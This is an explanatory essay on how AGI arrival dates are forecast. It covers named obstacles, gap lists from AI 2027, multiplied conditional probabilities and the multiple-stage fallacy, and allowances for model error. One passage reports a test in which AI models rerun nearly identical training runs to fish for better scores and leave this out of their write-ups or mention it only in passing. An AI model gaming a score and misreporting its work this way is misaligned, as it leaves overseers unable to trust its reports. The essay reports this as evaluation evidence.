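This time, OpenAI's model seems to have solved more than just the easy problems. Leech and colleagues report that the solved problems include 90 from a list of the top 500 open problems, and at least three at the level of a Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics. Only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was doing more than searching for exceptions. Bar-Hillel's warning may well apply to the rest of the problems the model tried, more than nine in ten, on which OpenAI published nothing.

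A better reason for caution is that mathematics suits the way developers now train models. A computer can check a formal proof, so a model can make millions of attempts and learn from the ones that pass. Much of the work that AGI would have to do cannot be checked this way.

### Obstacles that people can name today

Researchers have named several abilities that AI may lack. This makes them known unknowns, and a forecaster can look at evidence on each.

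One possible obstacle is learning on the job. A new employee may be no use in the first week and very good after a year, but a language model normally starts each task with the abilities its developers gave it. The research group Epoch AI tests whether models get better at a complex board game by playing it. *The Epoch Brief* (Epoch AI, 2026) reports that the results suggest models struggle to learn from experience. It is unclear whether fixing this would take a new training method or only a better way of keeping notes.

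Another obstacle is coping with unfamiliar problems, which the ARC benchmark measures with puzzles that should be new to the models. MINT's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) describes how much the score can depend on the test's set-up. The official software discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's model GPT-5.6 Sol after every move and eventually deleted its older moves. When testers kept the reasoning and condensed the older moves, the score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. A large part of the model's apparent limitation came from the software around it, but the higher score is still low enough that the model may also have a real weakness.

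The ability to invent new methods may matter most, because an AI that had it could help to remove the other obstacles. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, October 2026) reports Epoch AI's first direct test of this ability. Owen and Bye chose a recent human invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), in which a model teaches itself from its own earlier mistakes. They asked two models that had never seen the SDPO paper to develop a new training technique that would beat a strong existing one. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips and no internet access, and had to do everything from thinking of ideas to analysing the experiments.

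Neither model came close to matching SDPO's improvement. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but its method slowed training. When Owen and Bye compared results after similar amounts of time and excluded gains from illegitimate reruns, the figure fell to 15%, and even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already had. Anthropic's Fable 5 achieved no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5 described this in its working as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned the reruns only in passing, and Sol's left them out. A human researcher would have to check everything, which removes much of the benefit of automating the work.

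Before Epoch AI published, newer models came out whose training data probably included the SDPO paper. GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly rebuilding SDPO, without mentioning it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but stopped after several experiments gave poor results. Epoch AI also gave Fable 5 the text of the original paper. None of these attempts matched the paper's result, so the models' difficulty was partly in carrying out an idea, not only in coming up with one.

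This result is good evidence about the models of mid-2026 but weak evidence of a lasting barrier, because the test covers only one invention and Owen and Bye think recent models score far better than those available a year earlier would have. The result also fits what AI companies report about their own work. According to The Decoder, Anthropic says Claude can handle the incremental research between major changes of approach. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, AI is taking over a good deal of the grind in AI research, but its capacity for insight there is unproven.

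In mathematics, by contrast, the same generation of models was producing original proofs. A likely reason for the difference is that a proof either passes a check or fails it, while a machine learning experiment gives a noisy score that a model can improve just by running the experiment again.

A forecaster can now ask whether the milestone needs each of these abilities and how long each would take to develop. Even if the answers cover a wide range, they will not account for an obstacle that is unforeseen in 2026, as common-sense knowledge was in 1956.

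### Are present methods enough?

Sarma and colleagues say the central disagreement in AGI forecasting is arguably whether developers can reach AGI by giving existing kinds of neural network more computing power and data, with modest improvements along the way. Some researchers expect this to work. Performance has risen predictably with scale over several orders of magnitude, and they see no principled reason for that to stop at any particular size. They think AGI could arrive in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

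Others think present systems lack something that scale won't supply, such as a working model of the physical world or an understanding of cause and effect. They point to failures on problems unlike those in the training data, and to estimates that developers will run out of good public text between 2026 and 2032. Those who think a few targeted inventions would be enough tend to expect AGI between the mid-2030s and the 2040s, while those who think it will take a wholly new approach expect it in the 2050s or later. In the strongest version of this view, present systems also can't invent their own replacement, so progress depends on human researchers.

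In early 2026, Sarma and colleagues suggested watching whether models that cost $10 billion or more to train could handle genuinely new problems. The mathematical results since then partly answer that question. A model can't look up the solution to an open problem in its training data, so these results count against the idea that language models only recombine text they have seen. They are weaker evidence about physical understanding, or about work where nobody can check the answer.

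By contrast, Epoch AI's test is direct evidence for the claim that present systems can't invent their successors. SDPO is a training technique, far more modest than a new kind of AI. Failing to match it is a bad sign for the models tested, but it is weak evidence about what models a few generations later could do.

Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a present method. Training models to reason in steps could count as either a modest improvement to language models or one of the missing inventions. If it was a missing invention, the sceptics were right that scale alone would not be enough, but the invention arrived within a few years. A forecaster can therefore be right that an obstacle exists and still predict a date that is far too late.

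### Later, or only wider?

AI research has had large surprises in both directions, unevenly spread. The predictions of the 1950s and 1960s came from people who had seen a few small demonstrations and assumed that the rest would be similar. Anyone who still forecasts that way should move their dates later. The shortcuts came mostly after researchers changed their methods. Many forecasters now extend measured trends instead of generalizing from a few demonstrations, so Herbert Simon's errors are poor evidence about theirs.

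A forecaster who extends a trend should also avoid counting obstacles twice. In the earlier example, seven doublings of the time horizon at seven months each gave a forecast of 49 months. Suppose researchers lost a fifth of their time during the trend to unforeseen obstacles. (The fraction is invented, and in practice hard to measure.) The 49 months then already include about ten months for such obstacles. Adding another ten would be justified only if future obstacles will be worse than past ones or future shortcuts rarer.

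If a trend comes from tasks that a computer can check, and the milestone also requires judgement or learning on the job, the forecaster should probably add time. But the forecaster can name the cause of that delay, and should weigh it against named factors that could bring the milestone forward, such as METR's estimate that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic.

The history of AI seems to justify a wider forecast to allow for obstacles and shortcuts that nobody can name, but the fact that surprises happen is not by itself a reason to move the median later. A forecaster's own record of scored forecasts would be better evidence than famous cases.

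Widening a forecast can raise its average without changing its median. Suppose a forecaster expects AGI in six years, then decides that an unforeseen shortcut could halve the wait and an unforeseen obstacle could double it. If the forecaster gives three, six and twelve years equal chances, the median is still six years, but the average rises to seven because doubling adds more years than halving removes.

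## Forecasts built from a list of steps

Some forecasters list what still has to happen before AGI arrives and estimate each item separately. They add up the times if the items are stages of work, or multiply the probabilities if the items are conditions that must all hold by a certain date. A list makes the known unknowns easy to inspect and argue about, but the forecaster has to allow separately for anything missing from it.

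### Seven gaps before a superhuman coder

*Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), written for the scenario *AI 2027*, adds up the durations of the steps leading to a superhuman coder. This is an AI that can do any coding task that an AI company's best engineer does, but 30 times faster. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies as it has research engineers, using 5% of its computing budget.

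They started from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that a computer can score, and estimated when AI would match the best human experts who had eight hours per task. They fitted a curve to past scores and extended it, which gave an estimate of 2026. They then listed what such an AI would still lack and estimated how many months of progress closing each gap would take. Two forecasters from the company FutureSearch did the same. The table gives the median estimates in months.

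| Gap | What the AI must be able to do | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | Finish projects that take people about a month | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Engineering complexity | Work in very large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Feedback loops | Work from a vague description, without ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Parallel projects | Handle several codebases that affect one another | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
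| Specialisation | Do the exact projects of an AI company | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Cost and speed | Do all this 30 times faster, in 30 times the numbers | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Other task difficulty gaps | Anything else a superhuman coder needs | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |
| Sum of the medians | | 42.5 | 32.6 | 74.6 |

The stated reason for the last row is "accounting for unknown unknowns". Its 80% intervals are wide, running from 1 to 30 months for Lifland, 0.5 to 18 for Jurkovic and 2 to 58.8 for FutureSearch.

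The months in the table assume the 2024 pace of progress, but the forecasters expected AI to speed up its own development. Lifland's median guess was that a superhuman coder would make algorithmic progress 8.5 times as fast, with the pace rising gradually until then. On those figures, a month in the table takes about half a calendar month, so Lifland's last row adds roughly three months to the wait. Lifland's full calculation gave a median of December 2028 and an 80% interval from December 2025 to some time after 2050.

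### How much the last row adds

The last row makes up about 13% of Lifland's total, 9% of Jurkovic's and 20% of FutureSearch's. These shares are rough, because adding medians does not give the median of the total.

As an invented example, suppose that two gaps will each take 1, 5 or 30 months, with equal chances. Each gap has a median of 5 months, so the two medians add up to 10. If the gaps are independent, the nine equally likely totals are 2, 6, 6, 10, 31, 31, 35, 35 and 60 months. The median total is 31 months because five of the nine totals include at least one 30-month gap.

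The average also differs from the median. Lifland and Jurkovic used a lognormal distribution for the row, in which the logarithm of the duration follows a bell curve. Its median is the geometric mean of the two ends of the 80% interval, so Lifland's interval gives √(1 × 30), or about 5.5 months. The average is

median × e^(σ²/2),

where σ, the spread of the logarithm, is ln(30) / 2.56, or about 1.33. That comes to 13 months. A company that loses the same amount of money for every month of delay should therefore budget for 13 months of unlisted gaps, not 5.5. (FutureSearch's figures don't fit this formula. A lognormal with an 80% interval of 2 to 58.8 months has a median of 10.8, not 14.7.)

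The gaps are probably not independent either. If working without feedback is hard for AI, working with large codebases may well be hard too. Lifland and Jurkovic therefore gave the gaps a correlation of 0.7 in their simulation. With that correlation, if one gap falls in the slowest tenth of its range, any other given gap has about a 47% chance of doing the same, compared with 10% if the gaps were independent.

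If the gaps in the two-gap example are perfectly correlated, the total can only be 2, 10 or 60 months, each with a one in three chance. The median falls back to 10, but the best and worst totals are each three times as likely as before. A correlation of 0.7 has a similar but weaker effect, making very early and very late dates more likely. Applying it to the last row also means guessing that unnamed gaps will be hard if the named ones are. That seems reasonable for further difficulties with coding, but less so for a quite different kind of obstacle.

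A more serious limitation is that the last row can only add time, because a lognormal duration is never negative and the forecasters defined each milestone as harder than the one before it. Their model included named factors that speed up progress, such as AI's help with research, but it did not allow for shortcuts that nobody had named. One remedy would be to multiply the total time by an uncertain factor that could shorten or lengthen it.

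### Where the estimate came from

Lifland supported the estimate for cost and speed with several paragraphs on how fast the price of running AI models had been falling. The appendix gives no reasoning for Lifland's and Jurkovic's numbers in the last row. FutureSearch's explanation for its number in that row repeats the explanation for the feedback-loops row word for word, perhaps through a copying mistake.

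The forecasters did not say how often earlier lists of this kind had turned out to be incomplete. Without that, it is hard to tell why Lifland's allowance should be 5.5 months rather than 2 or 20. The allowance is larger than the parallel-projects and specialisation rows combined.

Critics of this method also point out that people are bad at listing what a task requires, so new gaps keep appearing as AI crosses the old ones. For example, the list leaves out the ability to think of new research ideas. A superhuman coder doesn't need that ability, because by definition it only has to carry out experiments that others have thought of, but leaving it out of a forecast of AGI would be a serious omission.

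The objection can be expressed as a number and checked. Suppose that crossing a gap reveals on average *r* new gaps of typical size, and that crossing those reveals more at the same rate. The total is then the original total divided by 1 − *r*. Lifland's last row raises the total from 37 months, for the six named rows, to 42.5, which corresponds to an *r* of 0.13, or about one new gap for every eight crossed. If there were one new gap for every two crossed, the total would be 74 months, and if there were one for every gap crossed, the work would never end. A forecaster could estimate *r* by going back to earlier lists of what AI lacked and counting the new gaps found as the listed ones were crossed.

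Lifland and Jurkovic also made a simpler forecast by extending METR's trend in time horizons, and in that one Lifland made the allowance differently. He thought an AI that could fairly reliably finish six-month projects should be able to do the job, but he set the required horizon on METR's tasks at ten years, partly because those tasks leave out difficulties that come up in real work. Ten years is 20 times six months, or 4.3 more doublings, which adds about 19 months at his median doubling time of 4.5 months. This figure covers both named and unnamed gaps, so a reader can't tell how much of it is for the unknown. Lifland gave more weight to the list of gaps because he thought it useful to model them explicitly, although he and his colleagues write that the group's later AI Futures Model also started from time horizons.

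In May 2025 Lifland revised the list-based model, and the median moved from December 2028 to March 2030. None of the changes he listed affected the last row, which adds time for unlisted gaps. The largest change, a better treatment of diminishing returns to research, added eight months. Adding time for unlisted gaps does little to protect a forecast against a mistake in the calculation that uses the list.

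The row influenced the scenario less than readers might think. In the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, Lifland said that the timelines forecast mainly explained the team's reasoning, and that the team had not used its exact results in the scenario.

### How large should an allowance be?

People who plan other kinds of work have several rules for adding time or money for the unexpected. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter noted that people had once expected a computer to be world chess champion within ten years, and that ten years later this still seemed more than ten years away. He jokingly proposed Hofstadter's law, that everything takes longer than people think, even if they allow for the law. Planners can't use the law literally to decide how much time to add, because no amount would be enough.

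People often apply the law by doubling their estimate, but this adds the most time to forecasts that are already long. In *AI Timelines*, a 2023 dialogue, the forecasters Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil gave median estimates of 13, 4 and 40 years until AI would be able to do 99% of fully remote jobs. Doubling would add 4 years to Kokotajlo's estimate and 40 to Erdil's, although Erdil had presumably already allowed for far more difficulty.

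Psychologists have measured how much longer tasks take than people predict. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky introduced the term "planning fallacy" for the habit of predicting how long a task will take from the plan for it, while ignoring how long similar tasks took. In 1994 Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross reported asking psychology students when they would finish their theses. On average the students predicted 34 days and took 56. When asked to suppose that everything went as badly as it could, they predicted an average of 49 days.

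The students studied by Buehler and his colleagues were predicting how long their own work would take. When people predicted how long others would take, they tended to overestimate. An engineer who predicts when their AI company's next system will be ready may well commit the planning fallacy, but it is less clear that an outside forecaster of AGI does.

Engineers add a contingency to their estimates and reduce it as the design becomes firmer. It might be around 10% of the cost for a fully designed job and 30% or more for one that exists only as a sketch. The UK Treasury has published adjustments for optimism that depend on the type of project. For a standard building, planners should start by adding up to 4% to the duration and up to 24% to the cost. For a project that develops new equipment, the figures are up to 54% and up to 200%.

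Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects, derives the allowance from records. For a 2004 guide for the UK Department for Transport, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI collected the forecast and actual costs of 252 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects. The method, called reference class forecasting, has three steps:

- find finished projects of the same type;
- work out by what percentage each exceeded its forecast;
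- add the percentage that keeps the risk of a further overrun acceptably low.

Half of the rail projects had exceeded their budgets by more than 40%, and a fifth by more than 57%. A planner who accepts a 50% chance of an overrun therefore adds 40% to the budget of a new railway, and one who accepts a 20% chance adds 57%. For roads, the corresponding increases are 15% and 32%.

This kind of uplift accounts for unknown unknowns without anyone having to imagine them, because it is based on all past overruns, whatever their cause. The next table applies the rules to the 37 months in Lifland's six named rows. The railway uplift was calculated from costs, so applying it to time is only illustrative.

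| Rule | Percentage added | Months added to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| Contingency for a fully designed job | 10% | 4 |
| Lifland's row for other gaps | 15% | 5.5 |
| Railway uplift, even odds of an overrun | 40% | 15 |
| UK Treasury, duration of equipment development | 54% | 20 |
| Students' theses | 64% | 24 |

Lifland's allowance is close to the one for a job with finished drawings, but nobody has a finished design for a superhuman coder. That suggests the allowance was too small, though there are reasons not to replace it with 20 months straight away.

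Applying Flyvbjerg's uplifts to Lifland's forecast would count some uncertainty twice. The uplifts correct single-number estimates for every cause of overrun, including poor estimates of the listed items. Lifland had already given those items very wide intervals, so the extra row needed to cover only what was missing from the list. The forecasters' incentives may also differ. Railway promoters often have an interest in a low forecast, as the contractor for the F-111's navigation system did. Companies that want investment may have a similar interest in early dates for AGI, but an independent forecaster has less reason to share it.

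The choice of reference class also determines whether the correction moves the expected date later or earlier. For many years the International Energy Agency forecast far less new solar power than the world installed. If a planner had used those forecasts as the reference class, the uplift would have been negative, making the expected date earlier. Forecasting AGI resembles forecasting a railway project in some ways and the spread of solar panels in others. The most relevant class would be earlier forecasts of AI milestones made by the same method.

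Even a good reference class gives poor protection against extreme cases. Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported in 2011 that 1,471 information technology projects had gone over budget by 27% on average. But one in six exceeded its budget by an average of 200% and its schedule by almost 70%. Adding 27% to the budgets of those projects would have covered little of their overruns.

### Ten conditions for 2043

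Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) multiplied probabilities to reach their forecast in *Transformative AGI by 2043 is &lt;1% likely*, written for an essay contest run by the funder Open Philanthropy. Their milestone was AI that does nearly all valuable work at human cost or less, which they set at $25 an hour, including the cost of robot bodies where needed. The AI also had to be in use on a large scale. AI that was cleverer than any person but cost more than this to run would not count, so the milestone is considerably harder to reach than AGI in the usual sense.

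They estimated the probability of each of ten conditions, assuming the ones listed above it had been met, and then did the same for 2100.

| Condition | By 2043 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers invent the algorithms | 60% | 85% |
| AGI can learn faster than people | 40% | – |
| Running it costs less than $25 an hour | 16% | 75% |
| Companies build cheap, capable robots | 60% | 90% |
| Production of chips and power grows massively | 46% | 99% |
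| No derailment by regulation | 70% | 90% |
| No delay caused by AI itself | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by war | 70% | 90% |
| No derailment by pandemics | 90% | 95% |
| No derailment by economic depression | 95% | 98% |
| All of them | 0.4% | 41% |

(The second condition drops out for 2100 because the AI would have decades in which to learn.)

The lowest figure, 16%, comes from a comparison with the brain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders estimated that the brain does the equivalent of 10²⁰ to 10²¹ calculations a second, and gave an 80% chance that AGI would need between 10,000 times less and 10,000 times more than that. They thought computers were about 100,000 times less cost-efficient than brains and would improve at most 100-fold within 15 years. On those assumptions, AGI would be cheap enough only if it needed far less computing than a brain.

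No single row accounts for the result. If the 16% were 50%, the total would still be only 1.2%. The total is much more sensitive to a small error that affects every row. Keeping the 16% but halving the chance of failure in each of the other nine rows, so that 60% becomes 80% and 90% becomes 95%, raises the total to 3.3%, about eight times the original.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders acknowledge that multiplying ten probabilities is almost bound to give a low number, and ask whether their framework is a trick. They say it could be if they had estimated each step's probability without assuming that the earlier steps had succeeded, or if they had overlooked other routes to the same result, but they believe they did neither.

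### Steps that succeed or fail together

If ten independent steps each have a 65% chance of success, the chance that all ten succeed is 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%.

Now suppose the forecaster doesn't know how hard the problem is. In half of the possible worlds AGI is fairly easy and each step has a 90% chance. In the other half it is hard and each step has a 40% chance. Asked about any one step, the forecaster still says 65%. But the chance that all ten succeed is

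0.5 × 0.9¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.4¹⁰ = 17%.

Nearly all of this comes from the easy worlds. Each success is evidence that the forecaster is in one of them, so it raises the chance that the next step succeeds. That chance is 65% for the first step and, if every earlier step has succeeded, 75% for the second, 82% for the third and 88% by the fifth. Multiplying these figures gives the right answer, while using 65% for every step gives an answer 13 times too low.

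The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky describes a case of this in *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*. In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver listed six stages that Donald Trump would have to survive to win the Republican nomination. Silver gave him a 50% chance at each stage, or about 2% overall. After Trump had survived four stages, Silver's figures implied a 25% chance of surviving the last two, but prediction markets put it at 74%. Trump's success in the earlier stages had shown that he was a stronger candidate than Silver had thought, and so more likely to survive the remaining ones.

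A more cautious account, *Multiple stage fallacy*, accepts that Silver's low initial figure may have been reasonable. The clearer mistake was to give Trump even odds at the fifth and sixth stages if he had already passed the first four. Yudkowsky adds that knowing about this mistake is not enough to avoid it, because people find it hard to imagine how much they would change their minds after a run of surprises that hasn't happened.

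Allyn-Feuer and Sanders cite Silver's mistake. In reply to the charge of repeating it, they point out that many of their figures do depend on the success of earlier steps. They expected chip factories and power stations to be built far faster in a world on its way to AGI than otherwise. They also raised their estimates of the risk of war and regulation, because governments would see AGI coming.

Some rows still seem to take too little account of the rows above them. The war row is based largely on the risk that China will invade Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's AI chips. But if the world has already expanded chip production massively, as the fifth row requires, it has probably built many of the new factories elsewhere. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also assumed that transformative AGI, if it came by 2043, would come near the end of the period, when a delay of a few years would push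 it past the deadline. They advise readers who expect it within five or ten years to lower their estimates of the risk of derailment substantially. Someone unsure whether AGI is easy or hard should therefore use different figures for war, pandemics and depression in the two cases, as well as for the technical steps.

### Missing steps and missing routes

In the earlier example, ten independent steps with a 65% chance each gave a forecast of 1.3%. If the forecaster has missed two further steps, each with an 80% chance, the forecast falls to 0.9%. If the forecaster has instead missed an alternative route to AGI that doesn't need the listed steps and has a 10% chance, the forecast rises to 11%.

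Someone who gives a very high probability of AGI by some date should worry most about unlisted steps. Suppose the listed steps give a 90% chance. Two missing steps at 80% each would cut it to 58%, while an alternative route with a 10% chance would raise it only to 91%. Unlisted routes should be the main worry for someone who gives a very low probability.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders considered both kinds of surprise. They compare technology to a foggy forest where boulders block some paths. An expert who has found every known path blocked may have missed an open one, and a path that looks clear may be blocked further on. They also invite readers to add any necessary events the paper omits. But adding an event to the product can only lower the resulting probability, just as the last row in the *AI 2027* table can only lengthen the wait.

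The probability of unlisted routes therefore has to be added to the product. The total stays below 1% only if all unlisted routes to transformative AGI by 2043 have a combined probability of no more than about 0.6%, which is a very confident estimate for routes nobody has thought of.

The best defence of the list is that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders made its conditions very general. They didn't assume any particular kind of algorithm, and their only strong technical assumption was that the AI would run on electrically powered semiconductor chips. Their milestone requires AI to do physical work cheaply, so some kind of robot is part of the definition, and a way around robots would not count. On this view, the list already covers most surprises, as reasons why a condition might be easier to meet.

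This works better for robots than for the last five rows. Each of those covers an outside event that might delay AGI, but the list has no row for events that might speed it up. Fear of a rival could lead a government to spend heavily on AI, much as the Cold War led the United States to pay for the Moon landings. A forecaster could include that chance in the earlier rows, but it is easy to forget when each kind of disaster has its own row.

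The estimate of 41% for 2100 is a weaker defence than it may seem, because it shows only that multiplying a list of conditions can give a high number. The inputs for 2043 could still be wrong, and the list of routes could still be incomplete.

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders also argue that 0.4% is less extreme than it looks. They list 20 ways for the world to miss transformative AGI by 2043 and only two ways to reach it, which would suggest a starting probability of 2 in 22, or 9%. But they admit that someone could just as easily list 20 ways to reach it and two to miss it, which would give 91%, so the count supports neither figure.

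### Is multiplying stages a fallacy?

The third problem Yudkowsky names, after unconditional probabilities and missing alternatives, is that people avoid probabilities close to 0% or 100%. Suppose ten steps each have a true chance of 97%, so the chance that all of them succeed is 74%. A forecaster who has read about the dangers of overconfidence might refuse to go above 90% for any step, which lowers the estimate to 35%. If the forecaster then splits each step in two and gives every half 90%, the estimate falls to 12%, although nothing about the world has changed. Yudkowsky suspects that sceptics who want a low answer will be tempted to list more stages.

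The 2043 estimate shows traces of this. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders reached 90% for pandemics by multiplying 95% for natural ones by 95% for engineered ones, explaining that they "find it hard to have confidence approaching 100%". That caution is sensible for one number, but applying it to all ten always lowers the final estimate. A simple check is to estimate several rows together as well as separately. Someone who thinks there is a 75% chance that no outside event will push AGI past 2043 should notice that the five separate figures for avoiding such events multiply to 38%.

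Yudkowsky's advice never to use the method goes too far. The probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, and so on. If the conditional probabilities are right and the steps are all necessary, the product is right too. One reader who had made forecasts for the Good Judgment Project, a team in a large forecasting tournament, commented that the best forecasters there used this method all the time. Others worried that calling it a fallacy lets critics dismiss an estimate without saying which number is wrong.

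Yudkowsky's own worst example shows why that matters. It was the programmer Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics, freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them, would work. Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, treated Yudkowsky's three problems as ways this kind of model can go wrong. But Kaufman's original probabilities were already conditional on the earlier steps, and a reader who looked for the alleged errors found none of them obvious.

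That reader's main complaint was that Kaufman had given too high a probability to the list's entry for "other" things going wrong. Kaufman had already reduced it in a later version, after discussions with other people made him more confident that the list was complete. Consulting others is a better way to set such an allowance than picking a number alone. A smaller allowance is reasonable if several well-informed critics can't add anything important to the list, but if each of them adds something different, the list is probably still far from complete. The critics may share blind spots, in which case their agreement is only weak evidence that nothing is missing.

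*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* points out that forecasters who want an event to look likely can make the opposite mistake. Small overestimates add up across a list of routes to the event, just as small underestimates do across a list of steps. Suppose someone lists ten independent routes to AGI by a certain date and gives each a 10% chance. The chance that at least one works is then 65%. If the true chance of each is 2%, the answer should have been 18%.

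Correlation has the opposite effect here, lowering the chance that at least one route works. If easy and hard worlds are equally likely, and each of the ten routes has a 19% chance in easy worlds and a 1% chance in hard ones, each route still has a 10% chance overall, but the chance that at least one works falls from 65% to 49%. Routes that depend on the same uncertain idea tend to fail together, so ten of them help less than ten independent routes would.

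A forecaster can put all these corrections into one estimate. Take the ten steps at 65% again, with half of the possible worlds easy and half hard. Add two unlisted steps that are as easy or as hard as the others, so that there are 12 steps in all, and the 17% falls to 14%. Then allow a separate 10% chance that some unlisted route works even if the listed one fails:

14% + 86% × 10% = 23%.

The first calculation also used 65% for each step, and it gave 1.3%. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about how the steps are connected and what the list leaves out, neither of which appears in a table of ten probabilities.

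## The chance that the forecasting model is wrong

A forecaster who allows for missing steps and missing routes can still get the date badly wrong, because the calculation that connects them may be mistaken.

### Wrong inputs and wrong structure

A model's inputs, such as the current doubling time of the time horizon, may be uncertain. Forecasters usually account for this by running the model thousands of times with different values and reporting the spread of results. The model's structure may also be wrong, either in its equations or in what they leave out. More runs don't correct a structural mistake, because every run uses the same equations.

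Either kind can move an AGI forecast by years. Researcher Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model predicted AGI in 2040 with his original inputs. Computing power and algorithms then improved faster than he had expected. With newer data, the same model gives a median in the late 2020s or early 2030s, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025).

The AI Futures Project's own forecast moved the other way when the group rebuilt its model. With Lifland's median inputs, the simpler of the two *AI 2027* models forecast a superhuman coder in January 2027. Its replacement, the AI Futures Model, forecast one in December 2031. About two of those five years came from new estimates of the inputs and about three from new equations. The old equations did not account for research getting harder as the easy discoveries run out, or for the computing power that researchers need for experiments.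 A programming bug also exaggerated how much AI would speed up research on the way to the milestone.

In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) argue that a risk estimate can go wrong in the background theory, in the model that applies the theory to the case, or in the calculation. The bug was a calculation error, and leaving out the difficulty of research was a model error. Their most striking example of a model error is the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, which released 15 megatons when its designers had predicted 4 to 8. The designers understood the physics, but their model left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy, so varying the model's inputs would not have revealed the error.

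Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth was wrong because of a flaw in the underlying theory. He calculated from the planet's heat that it was between 20 and 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Radioactive decay heats the Earth from inside, and nobody knew of it when Kelvin did the calculation, so it was an unknown unknown for all physicists.

### Adding in the chance of a flaw

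A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg write X for the event and A for "the argument is sound", and use a standard rule of probability:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

The first term is the published estimate times the chance that the argument is sound. The second is the chance that the argument is flawed times the chance of the event if it is. In their example, a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks the report has a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one in a thousand chance of happening. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the published figure.

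For an AGI model, suppose a forecaster gives a 95% chance that the theory is adequate, a 90% chance that the model is adequate if the theory is, and a 95% chance that the code is correct. Multiplying these gives 81%, or roughly 80%. The forecaster then estimates what the probabilities would be if the model were no guide at all. (All the numbers are invented.)

| Event | If the model is sound (80%) | If it is not (20%) | Overall |
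|---|---|---|---|
| AGI by the end of 2028 | 1% | 15% | 3.8% |
| AGI by the end of 2035 | 50% | 45% | 49% |
| AGI by the end of 2070 | 99% | 80% | 95.2% |

The chance in the middle row hardly changes. In the top row it nearly quadruples, and about four-fifths of the new figure comes from cases in which the model is wrong. In the bottom row the chance of waiting beyond 2070 rises from 1% to almost 5%. Doubt about a model therefore doesn't inherently shift a forecast in one direction. It moves every probability towards what the forecaster would believe without the model, and it moves extreme probabilities the most.

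The estimates in the column for an unsound model are the weakest part of the exercise, and Ord and colleagues admit that they are usually the hardest to make. The chance that a model is flawed is a little easier to estimate. They cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received the scrutiny that leading journals get, and they treat retractions as a lower limit on serious errors. They also cite audits that found errors in about 88% of spreadsheets in everyday use.

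AGI models are closer to the spreadsheets, since they are new and combine measured trends with guesses. But Ord and colleagues count a model as sound if it is adequate for its purpose. An error of three months, for example, would matter little to a company planning for the next ten years.

### Weighting several models

A forecaster who distrusts one model can use several, give each a weight and average their probabilities. Ben did this with his two models, and the result was a probability over probabilities.

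Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report on biological anchors is the best-known early example in AGI forecasting. Cotra used several biological comparisons, from the learning one person does in a lifetime to the whole of evolution, and weighted them to estimate how much computation developers would need to train transformative AI. The report also allowed for better algorithms by treating them as extra computing power, and researchers call the total "effective compute". Its median date for the arrival of transformative AI was 2050.

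Cotra's forecast weighted several comparisons with biology, which reduced the risk of relying on the wrong one, but every comparison assumed that biology is a good guide. The AI Futures Project thinks trends in AI test scores now give better evidence than comparisons with the brain.

In August 2026 Lifland and colleagues applied the same idea to a nearer milestone, the Automated Coder. This is AI so good at programming that the leading AI company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Their model needs to know how much effective compute this would take, and they estimated it in three ways:

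- from METR's time horizon, by guessing which horizon would be long enough;
- from coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers;
- from the revenue of the leading AI company, by guessing what it would earn on reaching the milestone.

Each forecaster weighted the three, and the model mixed the results. Uplift got the most weight because its finishing line is the clearest.

A simplified version of the uplift method shows how it works. Kokotajlo thought AI was making engineers 2 times as fast, and that an Automated Coder would need an uplift of 20. In this method, the uplift minus 1 doubles at a steady rate. It must rise from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.25 doublings. At Kokotajlo's median of 5 months per doubling, that takes 21 months, ending in May 2028.

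The starting figure is very uncertain. An internal survey at Anthropic suggested an uplift of 4, while a METR study found 1.04 to 1.2. METR thought its figures were too low because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. The same calculation gives September 2027 with a starting figure of 4 and May 2029 with 1.2.

With Kokotajlo's inputs, all three methods gave nearly the same date in the full model, which made him slightly more confident. Agreement between models is good evidence when they could easily have disagreed. Suppose two models each have a 20% chance of being flawed. If the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is 4%. But if each model's 20% includes a 10% chance that a component they share is wrong, the chance that both are flawed is about 11%.

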